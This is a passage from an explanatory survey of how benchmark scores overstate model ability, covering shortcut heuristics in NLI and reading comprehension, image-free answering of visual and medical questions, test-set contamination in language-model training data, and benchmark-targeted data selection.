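| Lexical overlap: accept a hypothesis made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 16 |
| Subsequence: accept any unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 4 |
| Constituent: accept any complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 16 |

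The same BERT model, trained on MultiNLI, scored 84% on the MultiNLI test. Chance on HANS is 50%, because HANS merges neutral and contradiction into one label. When the rules happened to give the right answer, BERT was right 95% to 99% of the time. Its average over all of HANS was close to chance, at about 55%, because it answered "entailment" to almost everything, not because it guessed at random.

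Few examples in the training data would have taught the model not to use the lexical-overlap rule. MultiNLI's training set contains 2,158 pairs that fit the rule and 261 that break it, so the rule is right 89% of the time. The pairs in HANS are also somewhat harder for people, with crowdworkers averaging 76% accuracy and linguists 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well whether or not the hypothesis followed from the premise (75% and 77%), so they were probably not using such rules.

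In tests for *UNMASK* (2026), BERT trained in the usual way still failed on most non-entailed pairs, with accuracies of 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the three kinds. A training method designed to discourage shortcuts raised these to 55.5%, 19.3% and 34.7%, though the first figure varied widely between training runs.

### A distracting sentence

Reading comprehension had a similar problem. Models trained on SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia passages could often succeed by finding a sentence that resembled the question. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested this by adding one misleading sentence to the end of each passage. For a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution, the procedure was:

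1. Change key words in the question, so that "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. Choose a false answer of the right type, here "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and throw out any sentence that could really answer the question.

Across 16 published models, average F1, which gives partial credit when the predicted answer shares some words with the correct one, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In the four models that Jia and Liang analysed closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence.

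Human F1 also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but that drop overstates how much the sentences confused people. The procedure tried up to five versions of the sentence and kept the worst result, so a careless mistake on any one version lowered the score. With one randomly chosen sentence per passage, human F1 was 89.2, while the 16 models averaged about 47.

The models' ranking also changed. The model that ranked seventh on ordinary SQuAD came first on the altered passages, with an F1 of 46.6, while the original leader scored 39.4.

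### Training on the challenge set

A developer whose model fails a challenge set can add similar examples to the training data. Jia and Liang tried this with the BiDAF model, then tested it on a modified version of the attack that put the misleading sentence at the start of the passage and used different false answers.

| Test passages | F1, ordinary training | F1, training with misleading sentences |
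|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Misleading sentence at the end | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Misleading sentence at the start, new false answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The model gained more than 35 points on the challenge set but only five on a close variant. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual false answers. If the researchers had reported only the first two rows, the problem would have looked solved.

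Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned this kind of retraining into a diagnostic method. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on new data. They gave a model a small dose of challenge examples, usually a few hundred at most, and tested it again on both the original and the challenge set. Three results are possible:

- The gap closes and the original score holds. The model could learn the material, so the original training data probably lacked variety.
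- Neither score changes. The weakness probably lies in the model itself.
- The original score falls, whatever happens on the challenge set. The two datasets conflict in some way, for example because one contains artefacts that the other lacks.

They tested two inference models on five challenge sets derived from MultiNLI, and two reading models on adversarial SQuAD.

| Challenge set | What it changes | Result |
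|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | Gap closes |
| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | Gap closes |
| Spelling errors | Misspells words | Gap stays |
| Length mismatch | Adds "and true is true" five times to the premise | Gap stays |
| Numerical reasoning | Uses new pairs that require arithmetic | Gap closes, original score falls |
| Adversarial SQuAD | Adds a misleading sentence to the passage | Gap narrows by about 60%, original score falls |

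On word overlap and negation, 100 examples were enough for one of the models to close more than 90% of the gap. This suggests the original failure was shallow, but it doesn't show that the model now understands negation, because the added phrase is always the same and the model could have simply learned to ignore it.

The numerical result is odd, because no model learns arithmetic from 100 sentence pairs. Liu and colleagues found that the challenge set, which was built to catch shortcuts, had artefacts of its own. The phrases "more than" or "less than" appeared in 35% of its hypotheses, and 95% of those hypotheses were neutral. Three simple rules were enough to score above 80%. The models learned these new shortcuts at the expense of the original task.

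*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), a later study of reasoning about tables, found the same trade-off. Fine-tuning on 100 to 300 altered examples improved results on the altered test sets but lowered them on the original ones.

### Whether HANS-like training carries over

McCoy and colleagues ran a larger version of the experiment, adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MultiNLI's training set, an increase of about 8%. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100% in every category, and its MultiNLI score barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. Two of the other three models lost accuracy on MultiNLI, one falling from 72.4% to 66.0%.

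One would expect a perfect score if BERT had simply memorised the templates. McCoy and colleagues therefore trained the model five more times, each time leaving out six of HANS's 30 sentence types and testing on those six. In half of the 30 types, the hypothesis follows from the premise. The results in their appendix average as follows.

| BERT's average accuracy on sentence types left out of training | Before HANS-like training (%) | After (%) |
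|---|---|---|
| 15 types where the hypothesis does not follow | 12 | 56 |
| 15 types where it does follow | 98 | 73 |

The first row shows real transfer. For example, BERT learned that "the senators mentioned the artist" does not imply "the artist mentioned the senators" without training on any swapped sentences. The second row shows a loss of generality. Before the extra training, BERT always accepted that "the tourists supported the authors" follows from "the authors were supported by the tourists", but afterwards it never did. The extra training included many passive sentences whose hypotheses did not follow, and BERT had probably learned to reject passives altogether. This loss does not show in BERT's ordinary HANS score, which was 100%.

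Transfer to another team's challenge set was also mixed. That set compares people and animals in sentences such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", reusing the same words in a different order. On pairs where the hypothesis did not follow from the premise, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones, perhaps because most HANS sentences are short.

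HANS-like training thus helped most on sentences that resembled the added ones, as Mintun and colleagues found with image corruptions.

### What newer language models do with the clues

Large language models do not need special training on MultiNLI, so they might be expected to avoid its artefacts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight of them in November 2026 by deleting every noun from both sentences. People find many of the resulting items difficult or impossible to label. The measure was the share of above-chance accuracy that a model kept:

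R = 100 × (accuracy on altered items − chance) / (accuracy on intact items − chance)

RoBERTa, an older model, scores 87.8% on intact MultiNLI items and still gets about 72.5% right with all the nouns removed, which gives it an R of 72. Here a high R, which would normally count as robustness, suggests that the test is flawed, because the items are missing words that a reader needs to answer them.

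All the models that answered directly, including RoBERTa, had an R between 36 and 72 on MultiNLI. On ANLI, a dataset whose writers had to invent hypotheses that fooled strong models, their R was between 14 and 29. The one exception was Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers. Its R was 43 on MultiNLI and 38 on ANLI, though it was tested on only 400 items per task.

Memorised test items could also produce this pattern, but Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no link between robustness and several signs that the text had been in a model's training data. For a cleaner comparison, they built new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, with some hypotheses in MultiNLI's style and others written to avoid its best-known clues. The table gives the range across models.

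| New items | Accuracy, intact (%) | R without nouns | R with only nouns and verbs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI style | 98–100 | 50–75 | 42–59 |
| Without the clues | 93–98 | 37–57 | 62–74 |

The hypothesis-only shortcut inflated the scores of the 2018 models, but the first column shows that current models can judge new sentence pairs when the best-known clues are absent. They still use the clues when they are present. With nouns removed, every model kept more of its accuracy on the MultiNLI-style items than on the pairs without those clues. This advantage reversed in all seven models tested when only nouns and verbs were left, a change that removes clue words such as "not" and "no".

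The new items were fairly easy, and a single volunteer checked most of them. The hypotheses without clues were also longer, which could explain some of the difference. The instructions for writing them did not rule out word overlap, so the experiment does not directly test the HANS rules.

### Visual questions without the picture

A question about a picture can sometimes be answered from its text alone, just as a hypothesis can sometimes be labeled without its premise. A high score on such questions is weak evidence that a model can interpret images.

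*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on six image and video benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. The models also described the missing images in confident detail, and did so more than 60% of the time on a separate set of questions sent without images.

The 70–80% figure doesn't account for guessing. MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, offers five options per question, so a random guess is right 20% of the time. GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy but only 57% of its accuracy above chance. Gemini 3 Pro, the stronger of the two models, scored 68.8% with the images and 32.1% without them, by the counts that Asadi and colleagues give for a later part of the study. It kept only a quarter of its above-chance accuracy,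 so it was getting much more from the images than GPT-5.1 was.

In a more extreme test, they fine-tuned a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with every image removed. On the held-out test, it beat all the leading image models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison with the image models was unfair because they had not trained on ReXVQA's question patterns. The result is still strong evidence against the benchmark, because it shows that a model can rank first without seeing any X-rays.

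*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a model can answer a question from text alone. The model may already have learned the answer, such as the usual height of a refrigerator, or it may learn patterns in how the designers wrote the questions. To tell these apart, Brown, Yang and colleagues split a test set into five parts, trained a text-only model on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until every part had served as the test. Any improvement over the same model without this training must come from patterns in the test set.

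The text-only model gained 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, a set of questions about space and distance in videos. More than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". The model gained nothing on MMMU's university-level questions. GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU without the pictures, but success on them comes mostly from knowledge.

When a test's answers follow learnable patterns, ordinary training can look like an improvement in vision. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions generated the same way as those in VSI-Bench. Its score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the video and from 25.9 to 44.7 without it. The video added 10.8 points before training and 12.4 after, so nearly all of the 20-point gain was possible without the video.

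### Removing the guessable questions

Both teams tried to repair the benchmarks by deleting questions. Brown and colleagues removed 54% of VSI-Bench using filters based on answer statistics. On the remaining questions, the fine-tuned model scored 16.7 points higher with the video than without it, up from 12.4 on the full benchmark. Removing the same number of questions at random left the difference at 12.4.

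Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which eliminated about three-quarters of each of three benchmarks. This method is blunt, because three models guessing independently at random would eliminate 49% of five-option questions. The remaining questions may also be unusually misleading, since GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below chance.

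Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on all three benchmarks before and after, while second and third place changed on two of them. Guessable questions greatly inflated the scores but didn't hide which of these models was best, which fits Hardt's view that rankings hold up better than accuracies.

### Medical images removed or exchanged

The stakes are higher in medicine, where companies present benchmark scores as signs that a model can read scans. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from questions in two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. Each question also includes a short description of the case. They also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Random guessing would get 20% of these right.

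| Accuracy (%), with image → without | NEJM | JAMA | NEJM questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 → 67.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 66.3 → 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 → 65.0 | 84.8 → 74.9 | 67.4 → 37.1 |
| o3 | 80.9 → 67.0 | 84.8 → 82.7 | 61.7 → 37.7 |

The small drops on JAMA need not be a fault in the models, since a doctor might also reach the diagnosis from the case description. The results in the last column are harder to justify, and the answer options partly explain them. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell to 20%, the level of chance. The model had apparently been using familiar associations between questions and sets of options.

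More recent models show a similar pattern on newer questions. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and Lasik, 2026) tested models on image questions from Polish specialist exams. The best model scored 79.0%, and GPT-5.6 was the only one to beat the approximate human score on the questions with data from human candidates. But models also did better than chance when given only the answer options, and the question text helped them more than the image did.

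The drop in accuracy when images are removed is an ambiguous measure of how much a model uses them, because it also depends on what the model does without them. On the 175 questions, GPT-4o scored 3.4% without images, far below chance, because it usually refused to answer. Refusing is sensible, but it enlarges the drop and makes the model appear to rely heavily on the images. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) replaced the images in 60 Italian medical questions with blanks, and its results call for the same caution. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 83.2% to 55.3%, while three other models lost between 2.4 and 8.5 percentage points.

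Swapping in a different image avoids this problem because the model always receives an image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight openly available systems yes-or-no questions about X-rays, then substituted another patient's X-ray for which the correct answer was the opposite. A system that reads X-rays perfectly would change every answer.

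- LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, changed none. It said yes to every question it answered.
- Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15% of its correct answers, and about as many (14%) when the new X-ray had the same correct answer as the old one, so it was not following the finding.
- Three other image-and-text models changed 48% to 54%, and 22% to 26% when the correct answer stayed the same. They were using the image, but unreliably.

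Ordinary accuracy would not have separated these cases. A text-only model scored 55.3% on the full set of questions, ahead of LLaVA-Med (47.9%) and Mistral (46.6%). In one block of questions the correct answer was always yes, so the text-only model scored 91.8% there, higher than any system that used the image. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

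## Test questions and benchmark-like data in language-model training

The text-only model that beat radiologists on chest X-ray questions had been trained on other questions from the same source. Language models can get similar training by accident, because their training data includes much of the public web, where people copy, discuss and translate benchmark questions. Training data that contains test items, exact or reworded, is called contaminated. Developers can also prepare a model for a benchmark without using its test items, by choosing training text that resembles the benchmark.

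Developers train most language models in two stages, and test questions can enter at either one. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers use example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and rewards (reinforcement learning) to teach the base model to follow instructions and solve tasks.

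### Exact copies

A base model continues whatever text it receives, so a model that has memorised a test set may recite it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses this behaviour to check four publicly released base models for leaked test items from 20 benchmarks. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and could keep writing after its answer. A test item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any answer options or context, and the reference answer, and none of these was in its input.

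One of the four models, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, answered the first abstract-algebra question in MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and then wrote out the next three in order. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it reproduced a typing error ("examble") from the original. The table gives the share of leaked items in four benchmarks, and each model's average score over all 20 benchmarks before and after marking every leaked item wrong. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, OpenBookQA of elementary science questions, and GPQA of very difficult science questions.

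| Base model | HumanEval leaked (%) | OpenBookQA leaked (%) | GSM8K leaked (%) | GPQA leaked (%) | Average score | Average, leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7 | 0 | 5.1 | 0 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 85.4 | 80.1 | 34.6 | 85.2 | 68.6 |

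ERNIE falls from first place to last, but this change depends on giving no credit for leaked items. The recitations are about the strongest possible evidence of exposure, but the adjusted scores are a poor estimate of ability, because a model might have solved many of the leaked items anyway. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%, but the highest score it could have received with leaked items counted as wrong was 19.9%. These figures imply that it solved about 92% of the problems it could recite and about 86% of the others. Some of the others were probably in its training data too, so comparing the two rates doesn't show how much the leak raised its score.

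Controlled experiments show that the effect of contamination depends on how much test data the model trains on. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that test scores rose with the number of copies of the test set in the pretraining data, and that adding more fresh text reduced the effect. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that the effect partly fades as training continues, although it was still detectable at the end for test data repeated 144 times.

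Later training can also bring back a contamination effect that had faded. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), post-training inflated the scores of contaminated models by up to four points. After supervised fine-tuning, the gain was narrow, as these models did better on GSM8K and on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, but not on two related tests, GSMPlus and HumanEval. With reinforcement learning, the advantage shrank as models got larger and sometimes disappeared.

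### Why matching words misses reworded questions

Developers usually look for leaked benchmark items by comparing strings of words. The filter in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, removes any training document that shares a run of eight words with a benchmark item. It removed at most 0.026% of documents in any part of the data.

Consider how such a filter would handle two versions of one question:

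- "A train travels 60 miles in 1.5 hours. What is its average speed?"
- "How fast is a train going, on average, if it covers 60 miles in an hour and a half?"

A model that learns to answer a question can also answer a paraphrase of it, even if the longest run of words the two share is "60 miles in". A filter that removed every document with three matching words in a row would delete a large part of the web. Word matching also fails completely on translated questions and on programs rewritten with different variable names. The K2-Horizon developers acknowledge that their filter cannot find paraphrased or translated items.

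*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Yang and colleagues in which training on reworded test questions raised a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters, to the level of GPT-4.

Some developers now also compare the meanings of training examples and test questions. The filter in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) uses two measures of similarity to shortlist possible matches, and a language model then judges each one. The filter removed 20,671 post-training examples, about 0.09% of the data, which matched 6.0% of the questions in the 30 benchmarks checked.

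### Searching Olmo 3's training data

For most models, nobody outside the company can count the reworded test items. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception because its training data are public. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched them for semantic duplicates, meaning training examples with the same content as a test item in different words or code. The search had four steps:

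1. Take all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total.
2. Turn every training item and test item into an embedding, a list of numbers that a network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. For each test item, pick 100 candidates from each of five training datasets, all from the 0.1% with the most similar embeddings.
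4. Ask a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, whether each candidate is a duplicate, and have the stronger Gemini 3 Pro check the ones it accepts.

The definition covered any candidate that set the same task as the test item, set a more general task that included it, or gave the key idea for solving it.

By this definition, Olmo 3's data contained duplicates of every MBPP exercise and of 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The team also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set for ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the reinforcement-learning data. The Olmo developers have since fixed that error. The team found no duplicates of problems from MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories.

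The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds. One exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will contain such a function. Whether training on that code counts as contamination or as learning to program depends partly on how contamination is defined.

The CodeForces figure is more surprising, but it depends on how accurate the judges are. With 500 candidates per problem, a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about five wrong matches per problem. When the team checked 190 pairs by hand, Gemini 3 Flash had accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates, so the second check matters a lot. Missed duplicates lower the figure. The first judge missed 30% of one type of CodeForces duplicate, and the team did not search the other 99% of the pretraining data.

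Spiesberger and colleagues then ran seven decontamination filters on the duplicates they had found, including filters that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Olmo developers described in their own reports. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. The test slightly disadvantaged the filters, because the Olmo developers had already cleaned the data and had probably removed some of the easiest matches.

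### What a model learns from duplicates

Finding duplicates in the training data doesn't show that they raise scores, so Spiesberger and colleagues measured their effect. They split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on exact or semantic duplicates of one half. They wrote the semantic duplicates for the experiment and used Claude Opus 4.5 to generate worked answers. They then tested the model on the original items from both halves and on a related benchmark left out of the fine-tuning.

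| Benchmark (related test) | Duplicates used in training | Practised half (%) | Other half (%) | Related test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic, three kinds | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic, four kinds | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
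| MBPP (HumanEval) | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, accuracy on the unseen half rose by about 21 points, as much as on the half covered in training, so memorised answers cannot explain the gain. The model had learned to solve MuSR problems in general, but apparently nothing that helped with TrueDetective, another set of mysteries. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization. Training on text that had similar embeddings but did not duplicate any MuSR problem left accuracy nearly unchanged, at 65.3% and 68.6%, so a similar topic was not enough to produce the gain.

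The flat TrueDetective score is weak evidence, as the team acknowledges, because the test was too hard for the model from the start. Random guessing would get about 24%. Some of the MuSR gain probably came from the worked answers, since a better teacher model increased the gain further.

The other two benchmarks gave different results. Training on exact copies of ZebraLogic puzzles raised accuracy on both halves, but semantic duplicates had almost no effect, and the most heavily altered duplicates lowered accuracy by more than eight points. Many of the supposedly unseen puzzles were already in Olmo 3's training data, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

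MBPP is the clearest exception to the pattern. Training on semantic duplicates of its exercises raised accuracy by 7.2 points on the unseen half of MBPP and by 11.7 points on HumanEval. The model had become better at short Python problems in general. Training on exact copies mainly helped on the copied exercises.

#### A more realistic dose

In those experiments, the model trained on little besides the duplicates. To imitate ordinary training, the team first estimated how common duplicates are. Among the closest 0.1% of matches for an MBPP exercise, about 40% were genuine duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 training examples. The team then took 10,000 ordinary post-training examples and replaced 500 with duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR problems.

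| Base model | Gain on practised half (points) | Gain on other half (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

The gains are measured after ten passes through the data, relative to the same model trained only on the ordinary examples. Most look reliable. Olmo's gain on the unseen half is the least certain, because it had not appeared after five passes and is partly due to the uncontaminated model getting worse.

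This rate of duplication is realistic for an MBPP exercise, but probably not for MuSR. The search found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, and few reasoning puzzles are likely to be as common on the web as basic Python functions. The experiment shows how this rate would affect such a benchmark, but not that any released model was trained on data with this much duplication.

### Reworded GPQA questions in a released model

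Reworded test questions can end up in the training data of a released model, as happened with Soofi S, an open German and English model from a publicly funded German consortium. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that at its release on 13 July 2026, the model's advantages over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has an identical architecture, included 9.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA. Members of the public then inspected the training data and found reworded GPQA questions in English and German.

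The developers confirmed the finding and explained it in a revised report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026). One small dataset, about 0.05% of the mixture for the later part of pretraining, was supposed to contain reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks. Benchmarks normally have separate training and test portions, and the software chose the portion labelled "train". GPQA has only a test set, which is labelled "train" by default, so the software selected the test questions. The same mistake affected three other benchmarks, which the consortium had not used in its evaluation.

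During that part of training, the GPQA-Diamond score rose from 32.3% to 43.4%. The developers were watching it but noticed nothing odd, because it rose gradually and other scores were rising too (HumanEval by 18.3 points and the science and mathematics part of MMLU by 9.0). A sudden jump would have prompted an investigation, but a small amount of reworded material produced a rise that looked like ordinary learning.

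Nobody has retrained Soofi S without the test questions, so the size of the inflation is unknown. Soofi S beat Nemotron by 9.6 points on GPQA-Diamond but by only 1.1 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, and it scored slightly lower than Nemotron on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Contamination could therefore account for much of the GPQA lead, although Soofi S had larger leads on some tests with no known contamination.

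Droste and colleagues withdrew the GPQA scores and recalculated the averages for all 16 models in their comparison. The other rankings did not change. The software now checks each dataset against a list of approved portions, which would have prevented the mistake. It also scans the final mixture for matching strings of words, but this would probably have missed many of these questions because they were reworded or translated.

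### What happened to models trained on MMLU data in 2023

If the Soofi software had worked as intended, the model would still have trained on practice questions from the benchmarks. This is a common form of training on the test task, in which developers use knowledge of an evaluation without using its test items. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of its side effects in *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*. They continued training four small models on MMLU's official practice data. HellaSwag, in the table, tests everyday reasoning with questions about how a passage continues.

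| Model | MMLU (%) | HellaSwag (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion parameters | 24.0 → 35.8 | 38.7 → 37.3 | 2.1 → 0.1 |
| phi-1.5, 1.3 billion | 42.9 → 46.1 | 48.0 → 47.8 | 28.5 → 10.2 |
| OpenLLaMA, 3 billion | 26.5 → 43.1 | 49.4 → 47.3 | 3.3 → 0.0 |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 43.0 → 51.6 | 55.3 → 49.5 | 13.0 → 2.4 |

Every model's score rose on MMLU and fell on the other two. The models had probably learned to treat everything as a multiple-choice question, so the large drops may not mean that they had lost the ability to calculate. MMLU is multiple-choice, while GSM8K requires a written solution. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions that also requires written answers, three of the four models fell below 1%. On C3, a Chinese multiple-choice test, LLaMA-2 rose from 37.7% to 78.1%, although its pretraining data contained very little Chinese.

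Training on many benchmarks avoided most of the damage. When Zhou and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 on the training data of all their benchmarks, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K and 61.1% on HellaSwag, both higher than its scores before any extra training. When they also included the test items, models with 1.3 billion parameters outscored one with 65 billion on most tasks.

### Selecting pretraining data to resemble a benchmark

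Continued training on one narrow dataset is an extreme treatment. A milder and more practical method is to let the benchmarks decide which web pages a model reads in pretraining. Researchers at Apple developed one, benchmark-targeted ranking or BETR, in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). It gives the clearest measurement of a loss of generality from benchmark-like data, because the models trained from scratch on equal amounts of text and differed only in how that text was chosen. The method works as follows:

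1. Take the practice questions of the target benchmarks and a random sample of 10 million web documents, and compute an embedding for each.
2. For each practice question, rank all the sampled documents by how similar they are to it.
3. Give each document a score based on the best rank it got from any question. A document very close to one question beats a document moderately close to many.
4. Train a small, fast classifier to tell the top 10% of the sample from the rest.
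5. Run the classifier over the whole collection and keep the highest-scoring documents, up to 10% of all tokens.

If document j has rank r_ij for question i, and v is a function that gives better ranks a higher value, the score in step 3 is

S_j = max over i of v(r_ij)

Even the top-ranked of the selected documents were only moderately similar to their closest question, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5 (1 means identical embeddings), so they are not copies of the questions.

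The researchers also checked whether leaked test items could explain the results. Selecting documents by similarity to the test questions instead of the practice questions made almost no difference (62.4% and 62.3% average accuracy). Removing documents that shared strings of words with the test sets also made little difference (62.5% before and 62.3% after). String matching would miss reworded copies of test questions, but if test content were causing the gains, selecting documents by similarity to the test questions should have raised accuracy.

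#### One target at a time

In one experiment, the researchers targeted the selection at each of ten standard benchmarks separately. The table shows results for six of these targets and for a model targeted at all ten together. Lambada tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and WinoGrande tests whether it can tell what a pronoun refers to. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions. Each model has 7 billion parameters, and its score on its own target is in bold.

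| Data selected for | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | Lambada | MMLU | TriviaQA | WinoGrande | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | **51.4** | 58.1 | 63.3 | 48.4 | 25.3 | 68.7 | 58.1 |
| HellaSwag | 40.3 | **61.5** | 68.2 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 69.0 | 54.1 |
| Lambada | 31.1 | 53.1 | **75.5** | 26.2 | 25.5 | 70.6 | 52.1 |
| MMLU | 47.2 | 50.8 | 59.2 | **53.0** | 25.3 | 69.7 | 56.9 |
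| TriviaQA | 43.7 | 50.4 | 67.0 | 42.2 | **48.8** | 65.7 | 58.7 |
| WinoGrande | 37.0 | 59.8 | 75.7 | 27.7 | 21.7 | **72.2** | 54.6 |
| All ten | **49.7** | **59.9** | **74.0** | **48.9** | **40.4** | **71.0** | 62.3 |

Each model got the top score on its own target benchmark, or came within the margin of chance of it, but could do much worse on others. The models aimed at HellaSwag, Lambada and WinoGrande scored between 26% and 29% on MMLU, where guessing would get 25%. Those three models were also worse overall than one trained on unselected web text, which averaged 56.0 over the ten benchmarks.

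Selecting training data for one benchmark also raised scores on related ones. Data selected for ARC-Challenge improved MMLU scores, and data selected for WinoGrande produced the best Lambada score. As with image corruptions, gains carried over to tasks similar to the target, often at the expense of others.

#### Ten targets against thirty-nine

Aiming at all ten benchmarks together seems to avoid the problem, since the model trained that way did well on every one. The researchers then tested this approach on 39 other benchmarks, alongside a model aimed at those 39 and one trained on data selected by DCLM-Baseline, an established filter that looks for text resembling clear explanations and answers to instructions. Each model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, ten times as many as in the previous experiment.

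| Data selection | Average on the ten core benchmarks (%) | Average on the 39 others (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The model aimed at the ten benchmarks ranked first on them and last on the other 39. The same reversal occurred with a second collection of web text. Compared with DCLM-Baseline, the targeted model scored 1.7 points higher on the ten and 2.1 points lower on the 39. With all 49 benchmarks weighted equally, it averages 48.8%, against 50.1% for DCLM-Baseline. A user would have to give the ten more than 55% of the total weight for the targeted model to have the higher average.

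DCLM-Baseline may have had some advantage in this comparison. Most of it was chosen by trying out sources of text and keeping those that led to good benchmark scores, and the 39 benchmarks used here come from the same project's test suite. The model aimed at those 39 certainly had an advantage, so its 46.4% is not evidence of broad ability.

Its score on the ten core benchmarks is such evidence, because the researchers had not aimed it at any of them. It scored 65.0%, about the same as DCLM-Baseline's 64.8%, and on the second collection it scored 66.6% to DCLM-Baseline's 65.9%. The variety of targets made the difference, as scores on the ten hardly changed when the number of targets grew from one to five, then rose steadily as the researchers added more. Data selected to resemble code from GitHub led to lower scores than unselected text.

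Optimising for benchmarks therefore does not always make a model narrow. It narrowed models when the targets covered a small part of the intended range, but not when the targets were many and varied. In the arithmetic from the first section, a wider set of targets raises w, the share of the range that the benchmarks cover.

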